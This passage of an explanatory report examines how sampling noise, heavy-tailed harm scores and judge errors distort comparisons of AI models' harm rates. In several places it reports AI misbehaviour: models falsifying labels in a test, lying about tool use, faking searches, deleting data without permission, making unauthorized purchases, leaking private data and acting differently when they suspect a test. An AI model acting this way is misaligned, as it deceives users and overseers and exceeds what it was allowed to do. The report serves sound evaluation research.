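Records of real AI incidents mostly use scales of this kind. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed 1,498 incidents from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each incident has severity ratings for ten types of harm, but the ratings are ordinal, which means they rank the levels without measuring how far apart they are. Giudici and colleagues prefer ordinal ratings to numbers that nobody can justify, but an average severity then has no clear meaning until someone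 assigns a weight to each level.

When almost every incident gets one of the lowest ratings, weighting them by severity helps little. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents counted as negligible or minor, and only three counted as substantial, each with a weight of 10. The weighted total seemed to rise over time (p = 0.078) although the number of incidents had leveled off. A trend like that can depend heavily on the three substantial incidents and the weight chosen for them. *ERRORQUAKE* also says that its eight positive severity steps can't support claims about how a tail behaves at extreme values.

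### A rare failure mode

A model can cause little harm in nearly all situations but severe harm in one. Suppose its ordinary outputs average 1 unit of harm, but one output in 500 triggers a failure that causes 1,000 units. The true mean is about 3, but a sample of 100 outputs is unlikely to average close to that. There is an 82% chance that the sample contains no failures, in which case it averages about 1. If it contains one failure, it averages about 11.

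Comparisons between models suffer accordingly:

- Against a steady model that averages 2 units and has no such failure, the more harmful model looks safer in 82% of tests.
- If two identical models both have the failure mode, exactly one of them reveals it in 30% of tests, and that model then looks about 11 times as harmful or more.
- In 67% of tests neither reveals it, so the two models tie at a third of their true harm.

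Fitting a lognormal curve doesn't help. If the ordinary outputs are lognormal with σ = 0.5, a sample that misses the failure looks the same as one from a model without it, and the fitted curve gives a mean of 1. If the sample contains one failure, the fitted σ rises to about 0.86 and the fitted mean to only 1.4, less than half the true mean. It takes about 1,500 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and even then the standard error of the average is almost 40% of the true mean.

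*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a mixture of two distributions for picking times in a warehouse where an AI-driven robot replaces older machinery. With probability 1 − ε, the picking time follows the distribution already known for the older machines, and with a small probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures. Experts choose ε by judgment at first and revise it as data come in. They need to use judgment because a short test contains almost no information about ε, but as a result the estimated average harm mostly reflects their guess.

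Losses from cyberattacks and data leaks are an example of a mixture. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) plots losses from 2015 to 2024 and finds a bulge on the low side of the curve. Plotting each type of incident separately showed that the bulge came from many small accidental disclosures. The bulge was absent from the data for 2008 to 2017, and the institute suspects that new laws forced companies to report minor leaks. So the shape of the pooled distribution changed partly because of which incidents were recorded. The choice of prompts has the same influence in a test of AI models, because it determines how often each failure mode can appear.

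### Power laws

A power law with tail index α has infinite variance when α is 2 or less, and infinite mean when α is 1 or less.

When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the average of n scores still converges on the true mean, but more slowly than when the variance is finite. Sokolov and Eliazar give its typical error as proportional to n^(1/α − 1), rather than n^(−1/2).

| Tail index α | Error shrinks as | Outputs needed to halve the error |
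|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | about 2,000 times as many |

The formulas based on the CV no longer apply, because the true CV is infinite. An evaluator might not notice, since the CV of any sample is finite, although it tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

When α is at or below 1, the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe how the sample average then grows without limit as the sample grows. For a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, averaging more draws raises the chance that the average exceeds any given level. As with the sex surveys, the typical average grows in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), so at α = 0.7 it rises about 2.7-fold with every tenfold increase in outputs.

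When the distribution of harm scores has an infinite mean, the model with more outputs is more likely to look worse, however large the samples are. For the Lévy distribution, a standard example with α = 0.5, a model with ten times as many outputs as an identical one has the higher average in about 80% of tests, whether the samples are 10 and 100 or 100,000 and a million. With lognormal scores, the model with more outputs is also more likely to look worse, but the imbalance disappears once both samples are large enough.

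If two models have the same harm distribution, equal sample sizes make each equally likely to look worse. Chen and Wang also recommend methods based on the order of the values rather than their average. A median or 95th percentile is finite for any α, whereas conditional value at risk (CVaR) is infinite whenever the mean is.

No real harm is infinite, which is an obvious objection to models with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang accept this for money, because the world has a limited amount, but answer that infinite-mean models often fit the observed data better. Capping harm makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap. For a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 with α = 0.5, counting everything above a million as a million gives a mean of about 2,000. Raising the cap to 100 million gives a mean of about 20,000. An evaluator would therefore need to know the worst possible harm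 fairly well to estimate the average harm.

### Why samples rarely settle the shape

The practical difference between a lognormal and a power law can be very large, but it is seldom possible to tell them apart from data. On a plot of how common each score is, with both axes logarithmic, the tail of a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal curves downward. The lognormal's slope steepens by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold rise in the score, which is easy to see at σ = 1, where the change is 2.3, but hard to see at σ = 3, where it is only 0.26.

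To detect the bend, the evaluator has to measure the slope in at least two parts of the tail. When α is near 1 and 100 scores lie above a threshold, only about ten of them exceed ten times that threshold. A slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger than the bend. The two shapes are therefore hardest to tell apart when the spread is very wide, which is also when the choice between them matters most.

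80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, a review of research on job performance, calls the distinction "notoriously difficult" and suggests reporting how much of the total comes from the top 1% or 10%. That figure is a sensible description of the sample, but as an estimate of the true share it has the same weakness as the average when samples are small.

*Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing* (Schmoyer, Beauchamp and colleagues, 1996) shows that a small departure from the lognormal can make the mean infinite. This happens if the logarithms of the scores follow a t-distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. With 30 degrees of freedom, the setting that controls the weight of the tails, the cumulative probabilities of the two curves never differ by more than about half a percentage point, so a few hundred scores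 would rarely reveal the difference.

The infinite mean comes from values so extreme that no realistic test would produce one, so it is little help in predicting how an average of 500 outputs will behave. It is a good reason to distrust the formula exp(μ + σ²/2), which calculates the mean from a fitted curve and so depends on the part of the curve beyond the data. Schmoyer and colleagues suggest that distributions with lighter tails than the lognormal might work better for estimating means. They also simulated data from such distributions and found that the Shapiro-Wilk test, a common check for normality, did not easily detect that the data weren't lognormal. They advise that the ordinary average and its standard error may be the better choice if lognormality is at all doubtful.

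### Losses from real incidents

Researchers disagree about which distribution fits the harm from data breaches. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found a power law in the number of personal records lost per incident, with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches and rejected all but the lognormal.

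The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Maillart and Sornette fitted only the tail, and Edwards and colleagues call that power-law tail "indistinguishable" from the tail of their own lognormal. But the lognormal fits less well for breaches of more than a million records, and those few breaches affect the average most. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) later found that a generalized Pareto distribution fitted 9,015 entries from the same public database better than a lognormal did. Edwards and colleagues had rejected the generalized Pareto family, which includes power laws.

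Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, studied large breaches by outside hackers since 2014. A plain power law, with an estimated α of 0.35, fitted significantly worse than either a lognormal or a power law with a maximum, and those two were statistically indistinguishable. With 167 breaches, the standard error of the lognormal's μ was about as large as the estimate.

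Such a tail can pull the mean of a total far above its median. For American hacks in the second half of 2018, Wheatley and colleagues predicted a median of 0.5 billion stolen records and a mean of 1.6 billion. By May 2019, the count was about 4.5 billion. That is nine times the median and not far below their 90th percentile of 5.4 billion, though they describe it as close to the median.

The newest fit also doesn't clearly distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Henderson and colleagues studied more than 150 cyber incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each hit several organizations. A power law with α = 0.74 was plausible, and a lognormal fitted slightly but not significantly better. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. It predicts an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about every 206 years, but when they resampled the incidents, the standard deviation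 of that estimate was 621 years.

#### From records to money

Studies of financial losses divide in the same way. *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022) found that a lognormal distribution fitted three sets of cyber losses better than a Pareto or Weibull, though the smallest set had only 38 losses above zero. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly followed distributions with an infinite mean in every business sector. Chen and Wang cite tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. Six of the eight indices were below 1, but only two significantly so.

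Figures in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) may explain why both sides find support. About 5% of the losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17% exceeded $1 billion. These shares fall like a power law with α = 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million, and α = 0.92 between $100 million and $1 billion. Both values are below 1, as in an infinite-mean model, but α rises with the size of the loss, as it would for a lognormal. The paper's mean loss is about 160 times its median, which corresponds to σ = 3.2 if the losses are lognormal. The Cyentia Institute's median of $603,000 and mean of $14 million give σ = 2.5 under the same assumption.

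Whether the mean is infinite can depend on the unit of harm, for AI harm scores as well as for data breaches. Wheatley and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of records raised to the power 0.76 for moderate breaches, and to the power 0.3 in data that include larger ones. If the number of records has tail index α and cost is proportional to that number raised to the power β, the tail index of cost is α/β, ignoring other variation in cost. With α = 0.35, the index is 0.46 for β = 0.76, so average cost is infinite. For β = 0.3, it is 1.17 and average cost is finite.

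Nobody appears to have published a fitted distribution of the severity of AI incidents. *RiskNet* (2026) fits a power law to the number of news reports about each AI incident, which measures attention rather than harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers do little to control extreme risks. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), too few AI catastrophes have occurred to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster, so insurers will have to rely on data from cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents. Using cyber losses as a substitute would still leave the shape of the distribution uncertain, because it is unsettled whether they follow a lognormal or a power law.

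## Does the effect explain differences between deployed models on rare harmful outputs?

Sampling noise can't explain the clearest published differences between deployed models, but it can still determine how models rank on the rarest harms. Developers mostly compare deployed models by harm rate, which counts each output only as harmful or not. These scores aren't lognormal, but a rare harm produces much the same pattern. Most small samples contain no harmful outputs and make the model look perfectly safe, while a few contain one and make it look much worse than it is.

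If harmful outputs score 1 and all others score 0, a model with harm rate p has CV² = (1 − p)/p. This is the limit derived earlier for scores from 0 to 1. At one harmful output in 1,000, the CV is about 32, as high as for a lognormal with σ = 2.6.

### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose two models each produce one harmful output in 1,000, and an evaluator tests one on 500 outputs and the other on 5,000. The chance that the 500 outputs include no harmful ones is 0.999^500, or 61%. The 5,000 outputs almost always include at least one, so the model tested on 500 looks safer in about 61% of comparisons. It looks worse in about 38%, and the two tie in about 1%.

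One harmful output in 500 is a rate of 2 per 1,000, double the true rate. In the larger sample, each additional harmful output raises the measured rate by only a fifth of the true rate. The less tested model therefore looks worse less often than it looks safer, but the average gap is larger when it looks worse (1.6 per 1,000) than when it looks safer (1.0 per 1,000). The expected difference is zero, as it was for averages of lognormal scores.

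With 500 outputs each, the two models would tie in 47% of tests, usually because neither produced a harmful output. Even a model with twice the harm rate would produce no harmful outputs in 37% of samples of 500.

Unequal sample sizes are unlikely to change which model looks worse when the true rates are far apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which models labeled data for a simulated study of model welfare. GPT-6 Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Astra would probably have falsified no labels, but Sol would still have looked far worse.

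#### Smoothing zero counts

A rate of zero causes trouble when evaluators compare rates as ratios, because they can't divide by it. A common remedy, called Jeffreys smoothing, replaces K harmful outputs in N with

(K + ½)/(N + 1).

Smoothing reverses the advantage of the less tested model. It turns zero harmful outputs in 10,000 into an estimated rate of 5 per 100,000, and zero in 200,000 into 0.25 per 100,000. The model with the smaller sample then appears 20 times as harmful, although the judge found no harmful outputs from either model.

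The same reversal occurs in the example with 500 and 5,000 outputs:

| | Less tested model looks safer | Less tested model looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 61% | 38% |
| Smoothed rates | 34% | 66% |

Smoothing adds about half a harmful output to each sample. This doubles the expected rate for the model with 500 outputs but raises the other model's by 10%, so the smoothed rates are statistically biased.

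If one model produces no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples and another produces none in 200,000, reporting an upper limit for each rate avoids treating the two zeros as different measurements of harm. If the true rate is 3/N, a sample of N outputs has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. Zero in 10,000 is therefore compatible with rates up to about 30 per 100,000, and zero in 200,000 with rates up to about 1.5 per 100,000. The larger sample gives stronger evidence that the second model is safe, but it doesn't show that the second model is safer than the first.

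### OpenAI's forecasts of harm in use

In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of how well samples taken before a model's release predict its harm rates afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method they call Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
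2. Cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a judge model check the responses for each type of misbehavior, which gives a forecast rate.
4. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with violence and lying about using tools. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

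In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and model. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 responses for remarks in its reasoning about being tested to 322 for fabricated facts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and actual rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Williams and colleagues also found that their method had no overall advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same, and it was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories.

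The simulation, which used a large random sample of ordinary conversations, was more useful in the cases that matter for comparing models, where rates changed a lot. Among categories of prohibited content whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that have provoked bad responses before, was right in seven.

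#### The largest error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

We would expect a small sample to underestimate a rare behavior, but chance can't explain this underestimate. If the simulation used about 200,000 responses, the number of conversations available from GPT-5.2, the real rate would have produced about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to about three.

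To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that both the model and the prompts matched those in use. The largest errors mostly remained, which means the simulated setting differed from the real one. The researchers suspect the main problem was their software for generating responses, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the simulation had matched the real setting perfectly.

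#### Are the differences in use larger than chance?

We can also use the published rates to check roughly whether GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 really behaved differently in use. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If each conversation is independent, the two models' rates differ by more than two standard errors in 12 of the 20 categories, whereas we would expect about one if the true rates were identical. For example, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while asking for needless confirmation fell from 45 to 18.

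So most of these differences are not sampling artifacts, though the differences in the rarest categories are less certain. GPT-5.2's rate for extremist content, 0.8 per 100,000, is based on only about two flagged responses. GPT-5.4's rate was more than five times as high, but two more flagged responses from GPT-5.2 would have halved that ratio.

A difference too large to be chance may still have a cause other than the model. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and other settings during those periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new model.

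Some of the weekly variation is probably noise too. GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations covered about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would have had about three flagged responses a week, and a count that small can easily double or halve by chance.

Even samples of this size provide little information about the most serious harms. OpenAI states that its experiments can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. An evaluator can miss harmful outputs even after repeating a single prompt many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some prompts produce a harmful output only after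 10,000 or more attempts.

### Rankings from public conversations

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tries the same method on public conversations, because outside evaluators can't use ChatGPT's private ones. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people donated in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5 Thinking judged the responses in 19 categories, and the researchers compared the results with harm rates from real use.

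For each category, they ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and again by their real rates. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This is clearly better than chance, but rankings based on these public conversations often put two models in the wrong order. In the related test by Williams and colleagues, WildChat results correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

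Sampling noise could account for part of the disagreement. Suppose two models have true rates of 5 and 7.5 flagged responses per 100,000. In a sample of 100,000 responses from each, the less harmful model would have more flagged responses about 20% of the time, and the two would tie another 9% of the time. Such errors in the rarer categories of both lists would lower the correlation between them.

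The prompts were also a poor match for six of the harm categories, which mostly concern work with tools or long tasks, both rare in WildChat. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories, and adding more WildChat conversations would not fix that.

#### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies by the share of responses that the judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, marked as containing anything misaligned. Each model answered 10,000 WildChat prompts. This time they gave the judge no list of categories.

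They compared the result with scores from Anthropic's automated audits with Petri, which Leike had published in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike calls this measure "very imperfect" but the best available. Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs how a model acts in the high-stakes situations Petri is designed to create. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as hallucination, poor judgment about refusals or excessive compliance. In that case we could learn little from the agreement about rare, severe misbehavior.

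A harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs is absent from a sample of 10,000 about 90% of the time. If all 15 models had that rate, we would expect one or two cases in the whole study, and which models produced them would be a matter of chance. The WildChat ranking must therefore reflect much more common faults. It could still predict the rarer harms, but only if models that commit common faults more often also produce rare harms more often, which this study did not test.

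The agreement is good evidence that neither ranking is mostly noise, because random errors in two separate tests would be unlikely to put the models in the same order. Some of the agreement could come from the models' ages, though. Newer models generally did better in both tests, and a ranking by release date might have ordered many of the pairs the same way.

#### An OpenAI judge for OpenAI models

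The judge was not told which model had written each response, but Sheahan and Carroll still worry that, as an OpenAI model, it might have been more lenient toward responses that resembled its own, because OpenAI's models share policies and safety methods.

Repeating the ranking with another judge, o3, changed the order of only five of the 105 pairs. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preference for OpenAI models. The agreement with the Petri scores is more reassuring, because those came from a different company's audits. A strong preference in one test but not the other should have produced more than two disagreements. A weaker preference could still have changed the size of the gaps between models without changing their order.

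### False positives from the judge

When a harm is rare enough, most of the outputs a judge flags may be harmless. Suppose a harm occurs in one output in 100,000, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs, it would flag at most ten harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the measured rate would be roughly a hundred times the true rate.

These false positives can hide a real difference or create a false one:

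| | True rate per 100,000 | Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | Measured rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1 | 0.10% | 101 |
| Model F | 10 | 0.10% | 110 |
| Model G | 1 | 0.15% | 151 |

The table assumes that the judge catches every harmful output. F is ten times as harmful as E but looks only 9% worse. G is as harmful as E but looks about 50% worse, perhaps because it writes more frankly about violence in fiction and the judge mistakes some of that writing for real threats.

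False positives also make the measured rates steadier. A sample of 10,000 outputs from E would contain 0.1 harmful outputs on average, but the judge would flag about ten. An evaluator who saw similar counts in repeated samples might conclude that the sample was large enough, even though nearly all the flags were mistakes.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). When 0.1% of views involve such content, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% is wrong in about half of its flags. Missed cases affect the measured rate less, because a judge that misses 10% of violations lowers the rate by at most 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat sudden rises in their measurements as suspect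 until people have checked the items responsible.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can turn the earlier formula for the measured rate around:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f),

where f is the judge's false-positive rate and r is the share of harmful outputs that it catches. But for very rare harms, the evaluator would have to know f with extraordinary precision. If f is about 0.1%, estimating it to within one per 100,000 (one standard error) would take a random sample of about ten million harmless outputs with reliable labels. Having people review every flagged output is far cheaper, and removes the false positives without any need to know f.

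#### Missed harms

A judge that misses most harmful outputs makes the measured rate of harm too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. With a judge that weak, a measured rate of zero doesn't put an upper limit on the true rate unless people check the results independently.

A judge can also be much better at recognizing one model's mistakes than another's, as in the earlier example of two systems with equal harm rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed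 the same pattern, so the difference wasn't simply because Gemma 4 was judging a model from its own family.

Fiedler also found a case in which correcting both models' scores with the same error rates reversed their order and favored the less accurate model with high confidence. The study measured correct answers rather than harm, but the correction formula is the same.

#### How much could this affect OpenAI's figures?

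In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations, the judge's false positive rate must have been well below 0.1% for the rarest categories. GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000, including false positives, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about 3.7 per 100,000 harmless responses. A large part of the measured rate could still be false positives.

The close match between forecast and realized rates doesn't rule this out, because Williams and colleagues used the same judge before and after release, and similar mistakes would have raised both rates. Their results test how well the simulation predicts the judge's verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are accurate.

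### Different users, prompts and safeguards

Two identical models can have different harm rates after deployment because people ask them for different things. Suppose each model gives a harmful answer to one risky request in 1,000 and to no other requests. If risky requests make up 1% of one model's traffic and 5% of the other's, the harm rates are 1 and 5 per 100,000 requests.

The error analysis in Deployment Simulation gives a rough idea of how much this matters for a single product. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and then on conversations from GPT-5.4's own period. The change in prompts alone altered a category's rate by a factor of up to about 2.5. Products from different companies could differ more, because their users may have different ages, jobs and purposes.

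*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports views from US government workshops with AI developers, users and evaluators. Participants said that they lack systematic ways to compare models in use and that it is poorly understood who the users are. One said that measuring the uncertainty of monitoring results was "in fact, ignored". A ranking of deployed models by their published harm rates would have all of these problems.

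Giving both models the same tasks removes differences in users and prompts. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. A judge flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Two equally harmful models would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 tests, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference. Its size is less certain, since the 95% range for the true reduction in flagged attempts from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%.

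Both models worked in a simulated setting. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to have caused the difference, but a model can suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

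The same comparison can't show which model is worse at the most severe level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, because neither model had a flag at that level. According to OpenAI, the only such flags so far have been false positives or the result of tests designed to trigger them. Zero flags in 54,218 is compatible with true rates up to about 5.5 per 100,000 for either model, so one could be many times as dangerous as the other without the comparison showing it.

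Safeguards around a model can also change the size of the gap between models' harm rates, and even which model's rate is higher. OpenAI tested agents on office tasks with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation. The table shows how often the agents caused harm such as an unauthorized purchase or a leak of private data.

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
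|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate was about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and about 2.7 times with it. Luna and Sol swapped ranks, but the gaps between them were less than one percentage point and could be noise. Users get the policy by default, so the second column is closer to what they would experience. Many safety tests leave safeguards out to measure the model itself, so their results can differ from harm rates in use even when both samples are very large.

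## How can an evaluator tell a real difference from a sampling artifact?

An evaluator who finds a gap between two models' average harm scores needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. When scores are very skewed or harm is rare, ranges calculated by the standard method contain the true value less often than that, so an evaluator can mistake a sampling artifact for a real difference.

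### Why standard intervals are too narrow

The standard interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that the errors of the average follow a normal distribution, and the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the same scores. A sample that misses the severe outputs has a low average and a low standard deviation, so its interval is centered too low and is too narrow. Model A's five scores from the opening example average 1.86, with a standard interval of 0.2 to 3.6, which excludes the true mean of 7.39.

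In *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Log-Normal Distribution*, Olsson (2005) drew 1,000 samples of each size from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1 and recorded where the standard confidence interval for the mean fell.

| Scores in the sample | Interval contains the true mean | Interval is entirely too low | Interval is entirely too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
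| 1,000 | 93.8% | 4.8% | 1.4% |

Almost all of the misses understate the true mean, which matters most when sample sizes are unequal. If an evaluator compares ten scores from one model with 1,000 from an identical one, nearly all of the error comes from the smaller sample. The evaluator will find a significant difference about one time in six, and in almost all of those cases the less tested model will look safer.

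Yes-or-no scores have a similar problem. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

The result is much worse than that average for rare harms. If no output is harmful, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 500 outputs, this happens in 61% of tests, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 39% of the time.

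Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate. For zero harmful outputs in 500, it runs from 0 to 7.6 per 1,000.

They advise against a third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, because it is usually wider than it needs to be. But the extra width is useful for very rare harms. In the example with 500 outputs, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate in about 91% of tests, while the Clopper-Pearson interval contains it in about 99%.

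#### The bootstrap can't find a missing tail

Many evaluators use the bootstrap because it doesn't assume normal errors. A computer draws a new sample from the existing scores, with replacement, calculates its average and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages form the 95% confidence interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 10,000 redraws per sample, bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely when the benchmark was small.

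The redraws can only contain scores that the evaluator already has. The earlier model's ordinary outputs average 1 unit of harm, but one output in 500 causes 1,000 units. In 82% of samples of 100 outputs, that failure doesn't occur, so every redraw averages about 1. If the ordinary scores are lognormal with σ = 0.5, the bootstrap interval in those samples runs from about 0.9 to 1.1 however many redraws the evaluator makes, while the true mean is 3.

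An evaluator has to assume something about an outcome that never occurred in order to allow for it. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) does this for graded rubrics by adding one imaginary output at every level of the scale before calculating the average and its uncertainty. Model C in the rubric example had no outputs at the top level, where harm is 1,000. Its average harm was 13.6, with a standard error of 2.9. Adding the imaginary outputs to its 100 real ones raises the average to 24 and its uncertainty to a standard deviation of about 10.

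The wider uncertainty is more realistic, but most of the increase comes from a single severe output that the model never produced. The imaginary outputs leave the ranking unchanged when the models have equal sample sizes, but otherwise they make the less tested model look worse, as smoothing zero counts does.

Hariri and colleagues also propose declaring no winner if two models' intervals overlap. If both averages have the same standard error, identical models would produce non-overlapping intervals less than 1% of the time, so this rule will miss many real differences that a 95% interval for the gap between the averages would detect.

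### An interval for a lognormal mean

If the scores really are lognormal, an evaluator can do better by working with their logarithms. The statistician David Cox suggested a method that uses only the mean ȳ and standard deviation s of the n logarithms. The interval for the logarithm of the true mean is

ȳ + s²/2 ± z × √(s²/n + s⁴/(2(n − 1))),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Taking the exponential of both ends gives the interval for the mean itself.

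The center follows from the formula for a lognormal mean, exp(μ + σ²/2). Under the square root, s²/n is the uncertainty in ȳ, and s⁴/(2(n − 1)) is the uncertainty in s²/2. The second term is about half the first at σ = 1 and about twice the first at σ = 2. So when scores vary a lot, most of the uncertainty about average harm comes from estimating the spread.

In Olsson's worked example, the logs of 40 scores have a mean of 5.127 and a variance of 1.010. The true mean of the scores is 245. Cox's method gives an interval of 190 to 410, and the standard method gives 179 to 371. Olsson suggests replacing the 1.96 in Cox's formula with the slightly larger value from the t-distribution, to allow for a poorly estimated standard deviation. In simulated samples of ten scores, the modified interval contained the true mean 93.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the standard interval.

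For model A's five scores, the t-based version gives an interval of 0.27 to 21, and for model B's it gives 0.05 to about 8,000. Both intervals contain the true mean of 7.39, but they are too wide to be useful, because five scores are too few to estimate the mean precisely when σ is 2.

Cox's interval depends on the assumption that the scores are lognormal. It can't use scores of zero or account for a rare failure that the sample missed. Olsson tested it only on exactly lognormal data, and all of the methods did somewhat worse when σ rose from 1 to 2.

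### Log-scale and rank tests answer another question

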